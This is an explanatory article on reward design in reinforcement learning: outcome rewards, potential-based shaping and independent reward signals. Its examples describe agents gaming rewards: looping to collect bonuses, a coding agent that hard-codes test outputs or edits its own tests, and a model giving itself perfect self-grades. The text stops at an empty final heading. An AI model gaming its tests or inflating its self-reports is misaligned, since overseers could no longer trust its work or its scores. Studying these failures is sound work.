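# Principles of reward design in reinforcement learning: outcomes, independent signals, calibrated and bounded proxies, and separate reward components

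## How a reward function steers learning, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a road or a folder of source code. A reward function turns what happened into a number, the reward, and training changes the agent so that it gets more reward. Nobody shows the agent a correct answer, so the reward function has to convey everything the designer wants. Writing that function therefore amounts to defining the task, and any mistake in it becomes part of the task the agent learns.

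### The learning loop

Consider an agent in a maze that gets a reward of −1 for every step until it finds the exit. At each step it observes its situation s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r and a new situation. The attempt ends at the exit or at a step limit. The training algorithm then makes the actions that turned out well more likely and the others less likely, and the loop starts again, often millions of times over. Four quantities describe the process:

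- The policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the agent picks action a in situation s. In most modern systems a neural network computes it, and training changes the network's weights.
- The return, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; γ = 1 means no discounting.
- The value function, V(s) ≈ E[G | s], is the agent's learned estimate of the return still to come from situation s. The network that learns it is the critic.
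- The advantage, A = G − V(s), is how much better things went after an action than the critic expected.

Suppose the critic's estimate at some junction is −12, meaning twelve more steps to the exit. The agent turns left and reaches the exit in eight. The left turn has an advantage of +4, so the update makes it more likely. If the agent had needed sixteen steps, the advantage would have been −4 and the update would have made the turn less likely. The update also scales with the size of the advantage, so an advantage of 40 produces an update ten times as large as an advantage of 4.

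A reward function gives every policy a single score, J(π) = E[G], which is its return averaged over many attempts. It therefore ranks all the ways the agent could behave, and training searches for one near the top. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. Different reward functions usually give different rankings, and if the ranking is wrong, a better algorithm only finds the policies at the top of it faster.

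### Training a language model with rewards

For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. The reward usually arrives once, at the end, with no discounting. Many current methods drop the critic and instead sample a group of responses to the same prompt, using the group's average reward as the expected score. A response's advantage is its reward minus that average. Some methods also divide this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average is 0.25. Without dividing by the spread, the two correct responses get an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal for that prompt.

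The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual formula sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Some developers use an AI judge instead of people to make the comparisons.

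The alternative to a learned reward model is a verifier, usually a program that checks the answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the reward model with a verification function, so that the policy gets a reward only when its response is verifiably correct. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, Verma (2026) lists unit tests, exact-match checks and overlap scores as typical verifiers, and says that a model learns taste from a learned judge but judgment from a program.

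Verifiers remove the errors of a learned judge, but they check very little of a response. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a verifier checking only the final answer gives the same score to a careful derivation and a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

Training of this kind starts from a model that already writes well, and strong pressure on the reward can wreck that. The traditional safeguard is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). It takes something off the reward when the model drifts from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model:

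objective = E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), with D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is large for a response that the trained model produces far more often than the reference model would, and zero for one that both produce equally often.

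Lambert derives the best policy under this objective in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. Each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy favours the better one by about 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. A response that the reference model would never produce still has zero probability, however high its reward.

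Designers added the penalty partly to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it. Lambert lists several 2026 recipes without it, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, he and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. He justifies this by arguing that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't close the gap that Wang and colleagues describe between what a verifier checks and what the designer wants, and errors in the reward matter more without the penalty.

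### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the measurable number that stands in for it during training. In practice the two almost always differ, because designers can rarely compute the true objective. Knox and colleagues list what a self-driving car's reward has to combine into one number: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. They found no research on measuring how well such a number matches the interests of the people it affects.

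Wang and colleagues write the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃, and call a reward misspecified whenever r̃ ranks responses in a different order from r*. Misspecification is very common and often does little harm, but optimising against the proxy can make it harmful. Early in training, the responses that score well on the proxy tend to be good, because they resemble the ones the proxy was designed for or trained on. As training continues, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that were rare before. The proxy's scores for those may be badly wrong, and nothing in the training loop corrects them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

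Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that damage it. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent also got rewards for hitting green blocks along the track, a case of reward shaping (extra rewards on the way to a goal), and the best policy became to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

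The learning algorithm worked correctly in that experiment, which is why a rising reward curve is weak evidence of success. Verma mentions a language-model run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. No proxy can be expected to be immune in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

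### Which changes to a reward matter

Some changes to a reward function change the task, while others change only the units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units, because it multiplies every policy's average return by that number and so leaves the ranking of policies the same.

Adding a constant is less innocent. If k is the constant and an attempt lasts T steps, the undiscounted return goes from G to G + kT. When T is the same for every attempt, all policies gain equally and the best one stays the best. When the agent's behaviour affects T, the constant pays the agent for longer or shorter attempts. In the maze, with a limit of 100 steps, adding 2 to each reward has this effect:

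- At −1 per step, leaving after 10 steps returns −10 and wandering to the limit returns −100, so leaving is better.
- At +1 per step, leaving after 10 steps returns +10 and wandering to the limit returns +100, so wandering is better.

The same distinction applies to language models. A constant added once per response cancels out because the group average changes by the same amount, but a constant added per token (a word fragment) rewards or penalizes length.

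The rule has three qualifications. First, scale does matter under a KL penalty, because the optimum depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Second, the rule covers multiplying and adding, but not every change that preserves the order of individual results. For example, if one policy always earns 5 and another earns 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, the second has the higher average, 6. Capping rewards at 8 lowers that average to 4, so the first policy now ranks higher, even though the individual results are still in the same order. Third, two rewards with the same best policy can differ greatly in how fast, or whether, an agent finds it, because the size of the reward affects the size of the updates.

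### A running example

An invented coding agent will serve to make the principles concrete. It receives a description of a bug and a set of ten tests, and it writes a patch. Its designer wants software that works for the people who use it. Its reward is a composite, a weighted sum of three components:

reward = share of tests passed + 0.2 × format score − 0.1 × length in thousands of tokens

The format score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the patch follows the project's conventions. The length penalty is there to discourage rambling. None of this looks foolish. Here are four attempts at the same bug, with their advantages relative to the group's average of 0.56:

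| Attempt | Tests passed | Format | Length (thousand tokens) | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine fix | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.90 | +0.34 |
| Patch that hard-codes the ten expected outputs | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | +0.59 |
| Honest attempt that mostly fails | 0.2 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| Tidy patch that does nothing | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

Training reinforces the hard-coded patch most strongly, even though it works only on the inputs in the ten tests. It gets the same test score as the genuine fix, but it is shorter and so receives a smaller length penalty. Training also discourages the honest attempt more than the patch that does nothing, so the agent learns to submit patches that do nothing when a bug is too difficult for it.

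Doubling the whole reward would double the four advantages without changing their order, and adding 1 to each reward would leave the advantages unchanged. Changing the weight of one component, however, can change the order. Raising the length weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the genuine fix's reward to 0.00, below the do-nothing patch's 0.16. The length penalty also has no limit. At the original weight, a patch of 30,000 tokens loses 3 points, three times what it could earn by passing every test.

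### The principles

Five principles of reward design address faults of this kind, each by answering a different question about the number the agent receives.

- What should the reward measure? It should measure the outcome the designer cares about, rather than behaviour that usually leads there.
- Who or what should produce it? It should come from an independent signal, one that the agent can influence only by changing how well it does the task.
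- Do its values mean what they appear to mean? The designer should check the proxy against the true objective on the behaviour it actually scores, including the behaviour that training brings about.
- How much can one reward, or one error in it, move the agent? Fixed limits and a sensible scale should keep any single score from dominating what the agent learns.
- How will anyone notice when it fails? The designer should measure and record each component separately, so that a rise in the total cannot hide a fall in the part that matters.

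## Rewarding outcomes rather than the means to them

The standard textbooks on reinforcement learning and artificial intelligence give the same advice on what a reward should measure. Sutton and Barto write that the reward conveys "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and Russell and Norvig tell designers to measure what they want to happen in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) compares Sutton and Barto's advice with what practitioners do. Knox and colleagues add that Sutton and Barto would put the designer's knowledge of good behaviour in the agent's initial policy or initial value function.

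An outcome here is something the designer wants for its own sake, while a means is behaviour or an intermediate situation that usually leads to it. For the coding agent, a working patch is the outcome and running the tests frequently is a means. Conduct can also be an outcome. If the designer objects to illegal driving in itself, obeying the law belongs in the reward.

The case for the rule is short. Suppose a designer adds a bonus w for each use of some means. A policy's score becomes

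J′(π) = J(π) + w · E[N]

where J is the average return from outcomes alone and N counts the uses. The bonus sets an exchange rate, and a policy that sacrifices some of the outcome moves up the ranking whenever it gains more than that in bonuses. Such policies may be rare at the start, but training searches for them.

Trading one outcome against another can be what the designer wants. In an example from Knox and colleagues, if fuel use and collisions are weighted correctly, burning fuel to avoid a collision raises the total reward. A bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane, by contrast, rewards a means, so it can rise while the driving as a whole gets worse.

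### What driving researchers rewarded

To check how well researchers follow the rule, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of them in detail and mostly with their authors' help. Thirteen clearly rewarded heuristics for good driving, and two more arguably did. The heuristics included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes, keeping away from other cars and, in one case, steering straight at all times. Each is bad advice in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

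They studied eight of the thirteen in detail. None of the eight separated the heuristic rewards from the true ones, and only one discussed the harm that heuristic rewards could do. In that paper, an agent in a racing game missed the best racing line because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues organise the review around eight sanity checks. A designer can apply most of them before training anything, but looking for learnable loopholes means watching what a trained agent does:

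| Check | What to look for | In the driving papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | Two attempts that people would rank the other way round | 7 of 9 reward functions score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Gambles with a good expected return that people would refuse | All 9 fail |
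| Learnable loopholes | A pattern of bad behaviour that raises the return | Nothing catastrophic; the car that stays mid-track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the reward | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two components that count the same outcome | Example: collision penalties and repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
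| Incomplete description | Unstated rewards, discount, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

A failure on any of the first four checks is a fault in the reward function, while a failure on any of the last four is only a warning. The preference check requires only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared the return for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with the return for leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed this calculation gave the drive with the crash a higher return, presumably because the bonuses for driving half the trip outweighed the collision penalty.

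The two remaining reward functions put the crash below staying parked, but that doesn't settle how far below it should be. For this Knox and colleagues use an indifference point, the success rate p at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

A hypothetical reward function for driving gives 1 point per kilometre and −50 for a collision. On a 10 km trip, a successful car earns 10, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 50 = −45, and a parked car earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same average reward when the probability of success is 45/55, or about 82%, so a car that crashes on about 18% of its trips scores as well as a parked car. That is 4.5 successful trips for each crash, or one collision every 50 km, which equals the ratio of the collision penalty to the reward per kilometre. A designer who would accept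 no more than one collision in 500,000 km would need a penalty of 500,000 points, and few people tuning weights by hand would think to try one that large.

As a rough comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The strictest would still approve of a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

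A practical argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that drives badly may learn never to move if crashing is penalized heavily. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would deal with it in training, either by starting from a better policy or by gradually raising the collision weight to its true value. The right penalty depends on how bad a collision is, which doesn't change as the agent learns to drive.

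### How a small reward for a means can take over

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that in some environments careful weighting does little to prevent errors like these, because even a slight reward for a means produces the worst possible result.

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. At the common state, the agent can stay or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε. From the middle state, it can stay or move to the goal. After the goal, it always returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the true objective is the average reward per step.

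Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal, so a cycle takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the way to the goal leads through the middle state, uses a proxy with a reward of 5 there:

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle to the goal | 99/102 ≈ 0.97 | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 |
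| Stay at the middle state | −1 | 5 |

Under this proxy, the goal's reward is still 20 times the middle state's. But the agent can reach the goal only about once every 102 steps, while it can collect the middle state's reward at every step. Training on the proxy therefore produces an agent that stays in the middle state and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest average any policy can get.

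Staying put becomes optimal at a reward far below 5. Marklund and colleagues (2025) prove in the extended version of the paper that this happens as soon as the middle state's reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here. At 1.00, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward. A designer who tried 0.98 would see no sign of trouble, because the best policy under the proxy is then also the best under the true reward.

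The middle state is tempting to reward because it has a high value, meaning that a lot of reward follows from it. Under the best policy its value is about 97 points above the common state's, although its own reward is −1. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value when, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V

for some β above 0, where r is the true reward and V the value under the best policy. With the numbers used here, β needs to be only just over 2% for the agent to get stuck.

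Not every environment is this fragile. The example depends on a high-reward state that the agent can't revisit often and a state of high value and poor reward where it can stay as long as it likes. The theorem covers only the three-state case, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They point to a similar result in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and its reward function, learned from human feedback, gave high rewards for climbing. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

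### Learning value from human choices

Nobody wrote a bonus for ladders into that reward function, so avoiding hand-written heuristics is not enough. People often choose something because of what they expect it to lead to, and Marklund and colleagues show how a standard reward-learning method turns those expectations into reward.

Suppose people compare two short clips of behaviour that start in the same state s₀. One ends in s₁ and the other in s₁′. A person who thinks ahead judges each clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it stops, so the probability of choosing the first clip is

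σ([r(s₀) + V(s₁)] − [r(s₀) + V(s₁′)]) = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

where σ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula. The learning method assumes that people look only at the rewards inside the clips. It models the same choice as σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)), where r̂ is the learned reward. Given enough data the two probabilities match, and then r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′). If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant everywhere. The method has learned the value function and labelled it reward.

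In the three-state example, setting the common state to 0 gives learned rewards of about 97 for the middle state and 99 for the goal. The agent gets 97 per step by staying in the middle and about 1.9 per step by cycling. This happens even with unlimited data and people who are always right about what leads to what.

Longer clips reduce the problem because they include more of the consequences, and the method then learns a mixture of reward and value. People comparing complete attempts have nothing left to anticipate only if the consequences end when the attempt does. When they compare two pieces of medical advice from a language model, for example, they are still judging what they expect to happen afterwards.

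The result also depends on how people judge actions. Some studies find that people rate an action against the best available one, which is closer to the advantage than to the value. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But in the same work, agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage did poorly.

### Sparse outcomes and potential-based shaping

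The usual objection to rewarding only outcomes is that agents can't learn from them. If a maze agent gets a reward only at the exit, every attempt earns the same reward until it happens to reach the exit, so it can't tell which actions are better. The same thing happens to a language model that fails every attempt at a problem. Robotics researchers therefore rely on extra rewards, known as shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) reports that well-designed shaping can make learning significantly faster, but that naive versions can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants.

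Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation that says roughly how promising it is. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true one. An agent that moves to a more promising situation gains, and one that moves to a less promising situation pays.

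Over a whole attempt the extra rewards almost entirely cancel. For three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the shaped return for an attempt of T steps as G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the term for the final state vanishes, the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and is therefore outside the agent's control. Every policy's average return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

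Two ways of rewarding progress show the difference. Suppose the agent starts 10 steps from the exit of the maze, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 100 steps. One designer adds 3 points for each step closer and nothing for steps away. Another uses the potential Φ = −3 × distance to the exit, with no discounting, which adds 3 points for each step closer and subtracts 3 for each step away.

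| Behaviour | True return | With the one-sided bonus | With the potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the exit, 10 steps | −10 | 20 | 20 |
| Three steps the wrong way, 16 steps in all | −16 | 23 | 14 |
| Back and forth until the limit | −100 | 50 | −70 |

The one-sided bonus exactly reverses the ranking, while the potential adds 30 to every row and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem with one-sided bonuses in 1998, when they rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting closer to a goal and it learned to ride in circles. The boat that circled to hit the same green blocks was collecting the same kind of bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that the bicycle failure prompted Ng and colleagues' result.

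The proof's conditions are easy to break by accident. If the task can go on forever, γ must be below 1 and Φ must be bounded, so that the last term goes to zero. If attempts end, Φ should be zero wherever they end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition for terminal states, and Bahrpeyma adds that time limits need a similar one. The table relies on Φ being zero at the time limit. Otherwise, an agent that stopped near the exit would keep a bonus that an agent further away would not.

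The potential should also stay fixed during training, or change in a controlled way. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still holds if each step uses the potential from when the agent left one situation and the potential from when it arrived at the next. Many systems store past steps and learn from them again later, and Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the arrival half of a stored step breaks the proof. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another extension, a 2015 method for converting any extra reward into a potential-based one. Later work showed that this method could change the best policy.

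The same method fixes the three-state example. Suppose Φ is 5 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere, again without discounting. The agent now gains 5 extra points on entering the middle state, loses 5 on leaving it, and gains nothing extra by staying, so the averages remain 0.97 for cycling and −1 for staying. Even the full value function is harmless when used as Φ. The agent gains about 97 points on reaching the middle and 2 more at the goal, then loses 99 on returning to the common state. Value is the natural choice of potential, and it caused harm earlier only because the agent could collect it again at every step.

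Potential-based shaping fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put the designer's knowledge in the initial value function. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates of each action's return already include the potential. The proof covers agents that keep their estimates in a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

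The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning or a correct task. A poor potential can guide the agent away from the exit for a long time, even though the best policy is unchanged. If the true reward is wrong, shaping preserves the error. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

In language model training, potential-based shaping can help only when the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. Suppose the coding agent's reward is shaped with a potential Φ equal to the share of tests its current code passes, and training compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average. The shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt at the same bug, so it cancels out in the comparison.

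### What designers do in practice

The safe method is more than 25 years old, yet designers seem to rely mostly on trial and error. They write a reward function, watch the agent, adjust the weights and try again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers examined the effects of trial and error through a large computational experiment and a study of people designing reward functions, both using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

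Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The agent avoids hunger only by eating, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so drinking is useful only because it allows the agent to eat. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The plain outcome reward is 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise.

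In the computational part, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, with ten runs for each, and ranked the functions by the true score. They then changed the discount or the learning rate (how far each update moves the agent's estimates) and ranked them again. The correlations between the original and new rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With one reward function, agents accumulated roughly 5,000 to 20,000 fed steps over a whole training run at a discount of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at a discount of 0.8. Tests with four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 reward functions gave similarly weak correlations, the highest being 0.25. A reward function that someone has tuned by watching one agent may therefore be tuned to that agent's settings. For two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, the plain outcome reward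 was the best of all 107.

In the user study, 30 participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. Booth and colleagues call the participants experts. To qualify, participants needed experience with reinforcement learning or an in-depth course on it, and 17 of the 30 were doctoral students.

- 97% shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain outcome.
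- 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half did when they were in opposite ones.
- Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 68% had overfitted. They had tried and abandoned a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

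The overfitting figure is the weakest of these. A case counted as overfitting if an alternative beat the final choice by the equivalent of four extra fed steps per attempt, even with just one of the three algorithms. The finding about wrong tasks is more worrying because a better algorithm can't fix that problem.

Transcripts of the sessions suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, while only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step instead of risking thirst on the way to the food. The values look sensible as ratings of how pleasant each situation is, but as rewards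 they give the hungry but not thirsty state the same role as the middle state in the three-state example.

The study covers one small task with a known true score, so the percentages may not carry over to larger projects. However, agents with limited time to learn can benefit from a reward that includes more than the outcome. In an earlier version of the same task, a 2009 search by Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best-performing reward function included a small incentive to drink. Booth and colleagues propose defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This also lets a designer report the true return and the shaped return separately. Knox and colleagues would allow trial and error on the shaping part. They would also let designers revise the true reward when an agent's behaviour changes the designers' view of what they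 want, but not merely because the agent is learning slowly.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

All these remedies assume that the true reward is observed at some point during training, but often it isn't. It may take months to learn whether a patch works for the people who use the software. Serious road accidents are so rare that a reasonably safe policy could drive for a very long time without producing one to learn from. Potential-based shaping can't help in such cases because it adds hints to an outcome reward, which is missing here.

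Regulators have the same difficulty. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report the distance driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. Knox and colleagues point out that disengagements often prevent collisions. A company with cautious safety drivers may therefore look worse on this measure but better on distance per collision. Each measure also covers only two of the many things that matter in driving.

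Marklund and colleagues describe a harder case, an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer, until they no longer need help. A cure takes months, but a minute's abstention can be observed immediately. If the therapist is rewarded for short abstentions, its best policy is to keep producing them and never move on, because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward. The company could notice this and fix the reward, but the next intermediate goal might cause the same problem.

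A designer in this position has to use a proxy, and the rule about outcomes can only help to choose one. The three-state example suggests asking how often the agent could collect the reward without getting closer to the outcome. A single reward for a patient who is still well six months after treatment ends is slow and noisy, but the therapist can't earn it by prolonging the treatment. A reward for every minute of abstention gives feedback within the session, but the therapist can earn more of it by prolonging the treatment. If only the quick measure is practical, the designer has to test whether it still tracks recovery once the agent has begun to optimise it.

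## Why an agent's own predictions should not be its reward

Even a reward for the right outcome can fail if the agent reports the outcome itself. Suppose the company behind the AI therapist rewards it for every patient who is well after six months, but lets the therapist decide which patients are well. Recording a patient as well is easier than helping them recover, so training would soon favour it. Similarly, a coding agent that rates its own patches or a language model that marks its own answers can earn reward by giving itself high marks. An agent's prediction of its own success can be informative, but it tends to become less so once the reward depends on it.

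### Two kinds of independence

A signal is causally independent of the agent if the agent's actions can reach it only through the state of the task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, write this as a condition on individual actions. Let s′ be the state after an action a, and let O(o | s′, a) be the probability that the measurement then comes out as o. The action is task-focused if

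O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

which means that someone who knows the state learns nothing more about the measurement from knowing the action. When the coding agent edits the program, the test results change because the program has changed. When it edits the file that holds the tests, the results change while the program stays the same.

"State" here has to mean the parts of the world that matter to the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a camera still shows what is in front of it even when that is a picture.

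A signal is statistically independent of the agent if its errors are unrelated to the agent's errors. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A judge that would also get 20 wrong accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about four questions, so the judge accepts at most about four wrong answers. A judge that is a copy of the agent is equally accurate, but it makes the same 20 errors and accepts all 20 wrong answers.

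A signal can have either kind of independence without the other, as these possible signals for the coding agent show:

| Signal | Causally independent? | Statistically independent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own rating of its patch | No | No |
| Other people's tests, in a folder the agent can edit | No | Yes, until the agent edits them |
| A review by a frozen copy of the agent, whose weights no longer change | Yes | No |
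| Other people's tests, where the agent can't reach them | Yes | Mostly |

The last entry is "mostly" because people and models can misread the same bug report in the same way.

A patch that hard-codes the ten expected outputs preserves causal independence. The tests still correctly measure what the program does with ten inputs, but they cover too few inputs. Africa and Ting reserve the term wireheading for interference with the measurement itself, which they treat as a special case of reward hacking. Better tests would detect hard-coding, but they wouldn't help if the agent could edit them.

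### Why training inflates a self-assigned grade

The argument against using an agent's own prediction as its reward has three premises:

1. The agent can alter the prediction. A language model's grade for its answer comes from the same network as the answer, and training changes both.
2. Altering the prediction is cheaper than doing the task better. Writing "10 out of 10" takes no more skill than writing "3 out of 10", while writing a better summary may take skill that the model lacks.
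3. Training reinforces whatever comes before a high reward, wherever the reward came from.

Suppose a model writes four summaries of an article and grades them 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the advantages are −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. If the grades are partly accurate, the update favours better summaries to some extent, but it also favours giving higher grades to summaries of the same quality. This happens as long as the grades vary from one attempt to the next, even if the model doesn't plan it or understand how training works.

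Self-assessment is harmless where one of these premises fails. Freezing the grader removes the first premise, and leaving the grade out of the reward removes the third. The second is the hardest to remove, because writing a different number takes no effort.

Africa and Ting turn the argument into a small decision problem. The state s is the prompt. An action is a pair (y, g), where y is the response and g is a grade between 0 and 1 that the model gives itself. The intended reward R*(s, y) is the true quality of the response, but the model receives g as its reward.

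They prove that a perfect grade beats every honest action. The proof assumes that a perfect grade is always available, and that honest actions earn on average at most r_task, which is below 1 because the model is imperfect. An agent that always gives itself 1 has a return of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. An agent that grades itself honestly once, and then does whatever pays best, has a return of at most

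r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The first return exceeds the second by at least 1 − r_task, which is positive. For example, with r_task = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 9.7. The calculation doesn't include the quality of the response, so nonsense with a perfect grade gets the same return as a good answer with a perfect grade. The minimum gap doesn't depend on the discount, and it grows as the task gets harder and honest grades get lower.

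### What happened when models graded themselves

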